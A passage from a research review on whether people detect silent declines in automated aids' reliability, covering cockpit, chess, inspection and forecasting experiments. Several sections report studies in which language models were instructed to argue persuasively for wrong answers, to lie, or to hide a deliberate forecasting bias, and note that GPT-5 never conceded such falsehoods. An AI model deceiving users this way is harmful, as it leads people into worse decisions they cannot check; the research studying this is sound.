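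The physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the errors would have done more harm to physicians without that training.

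## Lowering reliability partway through

If an aid gets worse partway through a session, its users can compare it with its earlier performance. Researchers have tried this with cockpit instruments, ship identification, colour judgments, chess and factory inspection. In some of these experiments people learned the right answer after every case, while in others they had only their own judgment to rely on.

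### Monitoring cockpit instruments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people monitored an automated system in a simulated aircraft. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first in more detail. In that experiment, 24 participants steered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while the system monitored four meters. Sixteen times in every 10-minute block, a pointer moved off centre. Usually the system turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to see the fault and press a key.

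The system acted on its own, so it was not a decision aid in the usual sense. But its failures were like the marks a mammography program fails to make, in that nothing drew the participant's attention to them.

For some participants the system caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for others it caught nine. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. All participants, including those with the changing system, received the same instructions. They were told that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also that they should concentrate on steering and fuel.

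They nevertheless caught far more of the missed faults. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people whose system never changed stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the number of missed faults stayed constant, people who had to catch seven per block did no better than people who had to catch two, so the difference did not arise because the changing system failed more often.

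Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people decide early how good a system is and stop checking it unless something makes them reconsider. If so, a change in reliability helps people monitor the system, even if nobody announces it. The finding that the level of reliability made no difference is less certain, because the researchers divided 24 people among four groups. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, cites a later experiment in which people caught a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable.

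For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the system off, so that it caught no faults. People who had worked with an unchanging system then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people who were used to the system changing.

Having other tasks also made a large difference in the simulation. When the meters were the only task, people caught almost every failure, whether or not the system's reliability varied. In another study that Gawron summarises, people who were also steering and managing fuel detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand, and less than 40% when an automated system did it. Pilots detected less than 60%.

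Detection rates like these concern single failures, and don't show whether anyone thought the system had become worse.

Autopilot failures are single events too, and how fast pilots detect them depends on what the failure looks like. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but 5 of 216 where it slowly steered off course. In a 1997 study with 24 pilots, Beringer and Harris found that detecting a runaway roll took one to five seconds, while detecting a slow drift in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes.

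The evidence is mixed on whether people notice more when they do part of the work themselves. In 1978, Kessel and Wickens had people press a trigger when the behaviour of a tracking system changed, and people who were steering detected the change faster and more accurately than people who were only watching. A year earlier, Ephrath and Curry had found the opposite with 15 professional pilots, who missed failures only in the part of the aircraft's motion they were controlling by hand. One explanation in Gawron's review is that steering gives useful clues but also takes attention, so it helps only when the workload is low enough.

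When a decision aid gets worse, the only sign may be that it errs more often, whereas an instrument that drifts even slowly eventually gives a plainly wrong reading.

### Ratings that lag behind the aid

*The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice* (2023) and *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported the ship classification experiments. Students said how confident they were in their own classification before they saw the aid's recommendation, and they rated the aid after each case.

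*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, which reanalysed the ratings, lists the schedules that the aid followed.

| Experiment and group | Cases 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, good start | 90% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 2023, poor start | 60% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 2022, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2022, good start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
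| 2022, poor start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 2022, temporary drop (three groups) | 90% | 30%, 50% or 70% | 90% | 90% |

From case 41 on, the two groups in the 2023 experiment had equally reliable aids, so any difference between their later ratings must come from their earlier experience or from chance. The group whose aid stayed at 75% shows how ratings move when reliability doesn't change, which many experiments on noticing can't show.

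On average, ratings moved towards the aid's true reliability but did not fully catch up during the session. The learning rates in the reanalysis indicate roughly how large the lag was. Suppose a student starts with an estimate of 95% and corrects it by 3% of the error after each case, a typical slow rate. After 40 cases with an aid that has fallen to 55%, the estimate will be about 67%. After 40 more at 95%, it will be about 87%, and after another 40 at 55%, about 64%. The estimate follows the aid's reliability up and down but never falls as low as 55%. Real ratings were less smooth, because students sometimes reacted sharply to a run of errors.

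Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a bad spell lowered ratings even after the aid had recovered. They describe the effect as durable, but slow learning would produce some of it without any lasting distrust. The same imaginary student, starting with an estimate of 90%, would be down to about 48% after 40 cases at 30% reliability. Once reliability returned to 90%, the estimate would be 78% after 40 cases and 86% after 80. Showing lasting distrust would require a gap in ratings that persists longer than slow learning can explain.

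The researchers excluded 20 of the 260 students from these results because they seemed not to be making real judgments. Some, for example, submitted the slider's starting value of 50% more than half of the time. Some of the 20 may have been bored, but others may have had no opinion of the aid. That is also evidence about whether people notice, and leaving these students out makes the group look more attentive than it was.

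### Accepting advice from an aid one rates lower

Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they rated its reliability above their confidence in their own classification. However, ratings and acceptance did not change together, and they diverged further after students experienced low reliability.

Some divergence makes sense, because students who notice the same decline may not all have a reason to act on it. With six types of ship to choose from, a student who is guessing will be right about one time in six, and so should still accept the aid's advice if its reliability falls from 95% to 55%. A student who is 70% sure of a different answer should accept the advice before the fall but reject it afterwards.

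When a student has already chosen the answer that the aid recommends, accepting the recommendation doesn't show what the student thinks of the aid. To tell whether a student acted on a lower opinion of the aid, the researcher needs cases where the student's answer differed from the aid's, and a measure of how sure the student was in each.

The students' ratings lagged even though the students had enough evidence to detect the change. With the right answer given after every case, an ideal observer would need about four cases to detect a fall from 95% to 55%, and the students had 40. To detect the fall from 90% to 75% in the 2023 experiment, an ideal observer would need about 32 cases, and the students had 80.

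### Trust in an aid that improves

Without feedback, ratings can fall while the aid is improving. Rittenberg and colleagues found this in a 2024 experiment, which *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on. In 300 trials, 98 people saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for just over a second and judged which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its recommendation before each pattern appeared.

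For 45 people, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, by 10 points with each new block of 50 trials. For the other 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. The instructions said that the aid's accuracy could vary from place to place, but not that it was changing in a particular direction. Every 10 trials, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

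Trust fell in both groups. Trust in the worsening aid held up at first and then declined, as if people had noticed after a delay. But trust in the improving aid declined steadily through all six blocks, including the last, when the aid was always right. As in the letter experiment, ratings fell although the aid had not got worse, perhaps because of boredom or disappointment.

The shapes of the two curves did differ significantly, so people were somewhat sensitive to reliability. Perhaps those who began with an aid that was right half the time dismissed it and stopped evaluating it. Rittenberg and colleagues tested this with 49 more people, whose aid was right 70% of the time at first, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

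That result supports the idea that a very bad start is hard to recover from. Unexpectedly, though, people with the 70% aid trusted it less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted a 50% aid, which was no better than chance. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have used the rating scale differently. With images this difficult and no feedback, participants may also have been unable to tell a 70% aid from a 50% one within 50 trials. Trust depended more strongly on the aid's reliability when people were more confident in their own judgment. That fits the calculation for users without feedback, in which agreement with the aid is informative only to the extent that the user is right.

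In the first experiment, people made more correct judgments as the aid improved, even though they said they trusted it less. They were apparently still using its recommendations when unsure. Accuracy alone can't prove this, because a person may reach the same answer as the aid independently, so *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* measured dependence on the aid directly.

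### Chess advice that turns bad

The drop was far larger in a 2022 chess experiment by Chong and colleagues. In each of 30 positions, 100 players chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. After position 20, the advice went from 80% correct to 20% correct for one group and from 20% to 80% for the other.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reanalysed the moves. In the group whose advice got worse, 69.6% of final choices were good in positions 11 to 20, 20.8% in positions 21 to 25, and 32.8% in positions 26 to 30. The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable change, so the later positions were not much harder and the worse advice caused the drop.

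By a rough calculation, the players followed about 81% of the AI's advice. This assumes that they followed it equally often before and after the change, whether or not it was right, and that their own moves were equally good throughout. The figure is the fall in their score divided by the fall in the AI's, or (0.696 − 0.208) / (0.80 − 0.20). In the five positions after the change, they scored about what someone who always followed the AI would have scored.

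The players can't fairly be blamed for those five positions, because even an ideal observer, given the answer after every move, would need about four cases to be 95% sure that reliability had fallen from 80% to 20%. Positions 26 to 30 are a fairer test, but the reanalysis does not report what players learned after each choice. If they learned whether the move was good, they had plenty of evidence by then. Without that feedback, they had to judge the advice from their own reading of the board, and a weak player might have had little reason to doubt it.

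The later improvement of 12 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.8) may mean that players had begun to reject the advice. Scores could also have risen without any change in behaviour. Advice that is right 20% of the time is right about twice in 10 positions, and more of the correct advice may have come in the last five. The reanalysis does not report how often players accepted the advice in each period.

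Of the 48 players in this group whose earlier scores were high enough for individual analysis, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their own earlier level. The others may have noticed that the advice had got worse and still not recovered, because knowing that an adviser is wrong does not reveal the right move. A player who noticed at once and ignored the AI from then on would have been playing unaided, and might never have regained a score that depended on good advice. The chess scores therefore show how much the decline hurt players' performance, but not when, or whether, they became aware of it.

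### Asking people to report a decline

Tan, Xu and Ma measured awareness directly in an experiment published in 2026 in the *International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics*. Sixty people each completed 12 scenarios in which they inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was five or ten percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become worse than in training.

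People reported larger drops in reliability sooner and more accurately. They were slower but more accurate when the aid started at 90% reliability than when it started at 75%. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise these results from the original experiment in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, then reanalyse the 720 scenarios to find out how large a drop had to be before people reported it.

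For each scenario, the researchers recorded whether the participant had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They fitted a logistic model in which the log odds of a report equal an intercept plus a slope times the loss in percentage points. The threshold is the loss at which the chance of a report reaches 50%. The log odds are zero at that point, so the threshold equals minus the intercept divided by the slope. By trial 100, the intercept for an aid that started at 75% was −0.788 and the slope was 0.312, so the threshold was 0.788 / 0.312, or about 2.5 points. For an aid that started at 90%, it was 2.359 / 0.514, or about 4.6 points.

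At face value, the better aid had to lose almost twice as much reliability as the worse one before people reported a decline. Tan and colleagues relate this to earlier ideas that a good record raises people's expectations of automation, and that they then take its first few errors for bad luck.

### How many reports were false

The published numbers also give an estimate of how often people reported a decline that had not happened. With no loss of reliability, the chance of a report depends only on the intercept. It is about 31%, or 1 / (1 + e^0.788), for the 75% aid and about 9%, or 1 / (1 + e^2.359), for the 90% aid. The 95% intervals for the intercepts correspond to 20% to 45% and 5% to 15%. The next table applies the same calculation to the earlier trials.

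| By trial | Loss needed, 75% start | Loss needed, 90% start | False reports, 75% start | False reports, 90% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points | 7% | 2% |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points | 14% | 4% |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points | 31% | 9% |

The thresholds for trial 20 are extrapolations, because nobody in the experiment saw a loss of more than 10 points. Later thresholds are lower partly because people had more evidence and partly because false reports had accumulated, since each button press counts for the rest of the scenario. If the trend in the intercept continued, the chance of a report for an unchanged 75% aid would reach 50% at around trial 150. The threshold would then be zero, even though people still could not detect every loss.

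The threshold of 2.5 points for the less reliable aid is therefore partly due to participants' readiness to press the button. The correction for false reports described earlier, (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*), removes most of the difference between the two aids.

| Loss | 75% start, reported by trial 100 | Corrected | 90% start, reported by trial 100 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | | 9% | |
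| 5 points | 68% | 54% | 55% | 51% |
| 10 points | 91% | 87% | 94% | 94% |

After the correction, half of people would notice a loss of about 4.6 points from 75% or 4.9 points from 90%. The correction shrinks the gap between these two thresholds from two points to about a third of a point. It rests on an assumption that may not hold, but the slopes support the same conclusion without it. Each additional point of loss raised the odds of a report by 37% when the aid started at 75% and by 67% when it started at 90%. People were more responsive to real losses in the better aid, as an ideal observer would be.

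Chance can also explain some of the false reports. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes 25 errors in 100 trials on average, but the number varies more than it does for a 90% aid. Someone who pressed the button after seeing five more errors than expected would falsely report a change about 15% of the time with a 75% aid and about 7% of the time with a 90% aid. That is a twofold difference, but participants made three and a half times as many false reports with the worse aid, so they probably also needed less evidence to report a change in it.

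### Differences between people

All of these percentages describe a participant with average readiness to report, but participants varied widely. In the model, the standard deviation of their individual intercepts was 1.9, which is larger than the effect of a five-point loss from 75%. With an aid that stayed at 75%, a participant one standard deviation above average would make a false report about 75% of the time, compared with about 6% for a participant one standard deviation below average.

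Because the distribution is so wide, the share of all participants who would make a false report differs from the figure for the average participant. That share is roughly 38% for an unchanged 75% aid and 18% for an unchanged 90% aid. An organisation that relied on one reviewer to raise the alarm could end up with someone who complains about a sound aid most of the time, or someone who says nothing until the loss of reliability is large.

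### How good the reports were

The average participant did about as well as someone who counts the aid's errors and presses the button at a fixed number. If errors fall at random and the aid starts at 90% reliability, a person who sees every error and presses at the fifteenth will have pressed by trial 100 in 7% of scenarios with no loss of reliability, 54% with a five-point loss and 92% with a ten-point loss. The average participant's figures were 9%, 55% and 94%. If the aid starts at 75%, pressing at the twenty-eighth error gives 28%, 70% and 94%, compared with 31%, 68% and 91% for the average participant.

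This comparison is useful even if participants weren't counting. It suggests that most of their mistakes came from limited evidence, since 100 trials are too few to show a small drop in reliability conclusively. An ideal observer needs about 240 cases to be 95% sure that reliability has fallen from 90% to 85%. However, if the researchers spread the errors more evenly than chance would, counting would have worked better than this, and participants would have done less well by comparison.

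The errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios, such as a scratch reported on a clean screen, and misses in the other half. The reanalysis doesn't include error type in its model, so its thresholds are averages over both kinds and may not be accurate for either.

### What the instruction changes

The researchers in the scratch experiment told participants to watch for a decline, gave them a training phase to learn what normal performance looked like, and provided a button for reporting a decline. Participants also had reason to expect one, because the aid got worse in eight of the 12 scenarios. People who use an aid at work usually have none of this help, and without the instruction they might report a decline later, or not at all.

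Participants' reports were also correct more often than they would be where real declines are rarer. For aids that started at 90%, the model's figures imply that about 95% of the reports an average participant made by trial 100 were correct. If the same person monitored 1,000 aids, of which only 50 had become worse, each by five percentage points, they would correctly report about 28 and falsely report about 82, so only about one report in four would be right. A manager who investigated several of these reports and found nothing might reasonably start to ignore them.

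## Withholding the right answers in forecasting and conversation

Someone inspecting a screen for scratches can check the aid's answer by looking again. With a forecast, the user has to wait to find out whether the aid was right, and a user who asks how to handle a quarrel with a relative may never find out. If the aid becomes worse, these last two users have little evidence of it.

A forecast can be hard to judge even after the event. A dry day doesn't prove that an aid was wrong to give rain a 70% chance. Such forecasts are sound if it rains about 70% of the time they are made, which becomes clear only over many days. Suppose an aid becomes overconfident and starts giving a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. An ideal observer who learns every outcome needs about 19 forecasts to be 95% sure that the probabilities are too high. If the aid gives these events an 80% chance instead,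 the observer needs about 105 forecasts, which would take two years at one a week.

Everyday advice is even harder to check. A person who accepts a job on an aid's recommendation never finds out how the job they turned down would have gone. If the job they took goes badly, the reason may be a new manager or a weak economy rather than bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also points out that people tend to consult language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to spot.

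### Five conversations with a language model

That paper, published in 2026, reports four experiments on how much people's reliance on a language model depends on outcome feedback, which means learning the correct answer after deciding. In the first three, students at an American university answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. For example, they had to say whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The researchers chose hard questions, and students got about 49% of them right, no better than guessing.

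Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since retired, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered. The table shows how many students switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

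| Experiment and last question | Outcome feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, student sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, student sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Experiment 1 had 123 students and Experiment 2 had 128. In both, the last question was one the student was very unsure about. Experiment 3 had 420 students, and its last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was a commission error. Experiment 3 also assigned feedback at random, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different students.

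With feedback, students relied much less on a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, because each group had only about 50 students. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong model to about 10 points in favour of the always-right one, so students may have been slightly sensitive to the model's record. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference to appear.

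Students who got feedback had strong evidence that the model was unreliable. If a student initially thought it equally likely that the model was right 90% of the time or half the time, four errors in a row would raise the odds of the lower figure to 625 to 1. Yet in Experiment 1, 61% of students still switched to the model's answer after it had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were unsure of their own answers. But there were only two possible answers, so anyone who had concluded that the model was always wrong should have kept their own.

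Feedback also made students easier to mislead when the model had a good record. In Experiment 3, the model that had always been right persuaded 67% of students to give up a correct answer when feedback had confirmed its record, compared with 38% when it had not. The model became misleading without warning, and a single case gave students no chance to notice the change.

### Rejecting claims without doubting the adviser

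The researchers also recorded how often students deferred to the model when it disagreed with them in the earlier conversations. In Experiment 1, between the first conversation and the fourth, this share rose from 80% to 95% for the always-right model. It fell from 77% to 54% for the model that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. Experiment 2 showed no systematic change. In Experiment 3, the shares with feedback moved in the same directions as in Experiment 1, from 74% to 90% and from 61% to 42%, but the trends were not statistically significant.

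The always-wrong model was less persuasive than the always-right model even in the first conversation, before it had a track record. It disagreed only with students who were right, while the always-right model disagreed only with students who were wrong. Students seem to have been harder to talk out of right answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback gave in 81% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

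These students rejected many wrong outputs even though nobody told them the answers. But in the last conversation, they relied on the always-wrong model as much as other students relied on the always-right one. The researchers suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Anna, in the pharmacy example, likewise caught five mislabelled prescriptions and thought no worse of the program.

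Students relied heavily on the bad model from the start, with no early period of caution. Those who said they had studied the subject were no better at resisting its arguments, but those who said they enjoyed demanding thinking were somewhat better.

### What students said about the adviser

After the last conversation, students rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had said things that were wrong and how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life.

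| Rating | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often wrong, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow it, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow it, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

When students got feedback, they clearly noticed that the always-wrong model was unreliable. They rated it as wrong very often and said they would be unlikely to follow it, although most had just followed it. But they couldn't tell why it was wrong. They thought it was about as likely that the model had made honest mistakes as that someone had told it to mislead them.

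The ratings without feedback are harder to interpret. Students thought the always-right model had been wrong less often than the other two, so some of them had noticed a difference. But they rated a model that was always wrong the same as one that was wrong half the time. The slider also started at 4. Students had to move it before continuing, but some who had no opinion may have put it back near the middle, which may partly explain the average of 4.0.

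Experiment 3 did not replicate even this modest result. Students' estimates of how often the adviser was wrong depended on its actual record only if they had feedback. Without feedback, they still found the always-wrong adviser less persuasive and were more inclined to suspect that it was misleading them on purpose. They may have vaguely sensed that something was wrong, or they may have remembered refusing to change their answers and inferred from this that the adviser was wrong.

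### One-line hints and human advisers

About half of the students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint from an "AI assistant" instead of having a conversation. The hint named an answer and gave no reasons. On the last question, 17% of these students switched their answer, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint when the previous four were correct, and 6% when the previous four were wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

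The model's record had a larger effect in percentage points in conversation than with hints, mainly because conversation persuaded more students overall. With feedback, a perfect record raised the odds of a switch about eightfold in conversation and fivefold with hints, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Conversation therefore did not clearly help students learn how reliable the model was.

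Conversation gave the students more to check. In the first four trials without feedback, they accepted 32% of the false hints that contradicted them and 25% of the true ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They rejected falsehoods more often only when the model had to argue its case.

Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers came from the general public, and all received feedback. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. Over all five conversations, the decision-makers ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a person 65% of the time. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after being right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

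Participants had nonetheless noticed the human advisers' records. When rating how often advisers were wrong, they gave 4.0 to people who had been right half the time and 2.8 to people with a perfect record. The ratings for the model were similar, at 4.0 and 2.4. One explanation for the weak effect on reliance is that the human advisers argued badly even for correct answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5% for the model. Participants could learn from the feedback that an adviser had been right and still have little faith in the adviser's reasoning.

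The researchers did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a person were split about evenly on whether their adviser was a person or an AI. The comparison therefore reflects differences in style of argument as much as differences in attitudes to people and machines.

### How far the conversation results reach

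Most of the evidence on feedback comes from students at one university, who had no money at stake and only five short conversations. Someone who uses an assistant for months sees far more of its work, on subjects they may know well. In real life, feedback also tends to be partial and open to dispute, whereas here the screen showed either the correct answer or nothing.

Unlike a typical faulty aid, the model also had the task of persuading people of its errors. When they got no feedback, students relied heavily on the adviser, even though the instructions warned that it might not always be correct and asked them to think critically, and the consent form mentioned deception. Users who get no such warning would probably be less careful.

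GPT-4.5 did, however, abandon its position in about 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. Almost half of these cases involved one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer 54% of the time. A student who saw this happen had good evidence against the model, even without feedback.

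GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had already removed the sourdough puzzle and five other questions, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions too. If newer models defend wrong answers more consistently, their users will lose this clue.

### A biased forecasting assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a deliberately bad forecasting aid. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, and could earn extra money for accuracy.

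Some participants used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, such as starting from the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Others used the same model instructed to ignore base rates, take an extreme view, admit no uncertainty and "try to hide that you are biased and a bad forecaster". A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

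The participants knew only that the website was a language-model assistant. They had to exchange at least one message with it and could then use it as much or as little as they liked. They got no outcome feedback while they were working because the answers would not be known for more than five weeks.

The researchers asked both versions for forecasts directly to check that the instructions had worked. The next table shows the errors in these forecasts, followed by the average errors of the people in each group. All errors are on the same scale, and lower is better.

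| Quantity | Careful assistant's forecast | Biased assistant's forecast | People with careful assistant | People with biased assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones transport index | −6% | +13% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
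| New AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The biased assistant's own forecasts were worse than the careful assistant's on every question. Yet the people who used it did about as well overall as those who used the careful assistant, with average errors of 0.64 and 0.68, and both groups did better than the control group, whose average error was 0.89. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out the Bitcoin question, which many people seem to have misunderstood, users of the careful assistant had the lowest error, at 0.40, compared with 0.47 for users of the biased assistant and 0.67 for the control group. The researchers decided to leave that question out after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

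A bad forecast can help people who have no idea what a reasonable number would be. Someone who doesn't know whether there are thousands or millions of commercial flights a day gains from a figure that is 46% too high. In the study, most of the biased group's advantage came from fewer extremely wrong answers.

The results differ when measured by medians, which are less sensitive to extreme answers. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.28 with the biased assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the careful assistant. The biased assistant seems to have kept some people from making wild guesses but led many others to worse answers. This suggests that people often followed its advice, but it doesn't show that they thought the advice was good.

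It is unknown whether anyone noticed the bias. The researchers asked for general comments at the end but report no ratings of the advice. The accuracy of the final answers can't show whether people noticed, as was also true for the physicians who received altered ChatGPT recommendations.

Forecasters could have detected some of the bias before the true values were known. Exchange rates seldom rise by 70% in five weeks, so a forecaster who looked up the current rate had reason to doubt the assistant's figure. One or two true values would have exposed errors as large as those for migrants and papers, but they arrived long after the session ended.

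### A single piece of bad advice

In the forecasting experiment, the assistant was biased throughout. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), by contrast, studied what happens after one bad recommendation. According to ProcessOnline's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor*, participants completed 14 trials with help from either an advanced computer system or a person experienced in managing operating rooms, and the advice on the seventh trial was bad.

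Prahl and Van Swol found no general preference for human advice over a computer's. After receiving bad advice, however, people quickly stopped using the computer's advice, but were much more forgiving of the human adviser.

Participants must have had some way to tell that the advice was bad. They may have learned the outcome, in which case the experiment shows how people respond to feedback about an error, or they may have recognised the advice as implausible without feedback, as a forecaster might with the exchange rate. Either way, giving up on an adviser after one error is a strong reaction. If someone starts out thinking an adviser is equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time, then after six good recommendations and one bad one, the probability that the adviser is the less accurate kind is only about 40%.

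Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, draws on the idea that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to be fallible. A single error by a machine is enough to contradict that expectation. This may help explain why the language model's record affected reliance more than a human adviser's did in the 2026 experiments.

Prahl also ran an experiment with 20 forecasts in which a new adviser took over after the tenth. People rated automated advice lower when the machine had replaced a human, and rated human advice higher when the human had replaced a machine. They at first used a machine's advice more when it had replaced a human than when it had replaced another machine, but they used it less after it gave bad advice. Their ratings therefore depended partly on how the adviser compared with the previous one. In an experiment that secretly makes an aid worse, the aid looks the same before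 and after, so nothing prompts users to make a new comparison.

A 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Prahl cites, found that people turned away from automated forecasts after errors, even when they knew that human forecasters made more or worse errors. This distrust depends on people being able to see the error. The students who talked to the always-wrong model without feedback had no confirmation of its errors, and they kept relying on it.

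### Judging advice by one's own answers

People can sometimes judge advice without learning the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes two earlier studies in which people did this with advice in a simpler form than conversation.

In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants estimated the years of historical events and received an adviser's estimate and range. People can judge the quality of such advice from the dates given. An adviser who dates the signing of the American constitution to 1450 obviously doesn't know, and neither does one whose range runs from 1100 to 2020. An estimate of 1778 is close enough to seem right to someone who half remembers the date. When an adviser only chooses between two answers, people have much less to judge by, because a wrong choice looks the same whether the adviser narrowly missed the truth or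 had no idea.

Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people could tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, apparently by trusting those who agreed with them confidently. This works if people are right more often than not. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The answers they agree on will be right about 90% of the time, so an adviser that is more confident about those answers is probably also more confident when it is right. If the person is only guessing, the answers they agree on will be right 80% of the time, the same as the adviser's answers in general.

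In the conversations with GPT-4.5, the researchers made agreement useless as a cue. Of the first four questions, each student had confidently got two right and two wrong. The always-right model agreed with the two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while the always-wrong model did the reverse. Every student therefore saw two agreements and two disagreements, whichever model they had. The experiments show that people without feedback learn little when agreement gives them no information, but not that they would ignore agreement when it was informative.

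If people judge an aid only on questions they feel sure about, its agreement with them is more informative, provided their confidence is justified. Confidence helped the students resist false claims, but only when they were right. Across the four experiments, when people were 90% confident in their own answers, a language model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they were 50% confident, the difference was about one point.

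People who judge an aid by their own confident answers can be misled, because those answers can be wrong. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Someone with that record who checked an aid only on questions they felt sure about would be right on 55% of them. If the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 70%, and its errors were independent of theirs, their rate of agreement with it would fall only from 54% to 52%. An ideal observer would need about 3,700 such questions to detect the drop, compared with 19 if they learned the right answers. The researchers chose the questions because people find them hard, so the problem would usually be less severe.

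Common misconceptions can even make a bad aid look better than a good one. One question was whether sinks generally drain in opposite directions in the northern and southern hemispheres. They do not, but someone who is sure they do will think an aid that gives the wrong answer is right and one that gives the correct answer is mistaken.

People who can't judge an aid by its answers may rely on what others tell them about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites a 2021 study by Lu and Yin as one of several in which people relied more on a system described to them as more accurate. If a silent update lowers an aid's reliability from 90% to 70%, the description its users were given will still list 90%.

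## Testing what makes detection more likely

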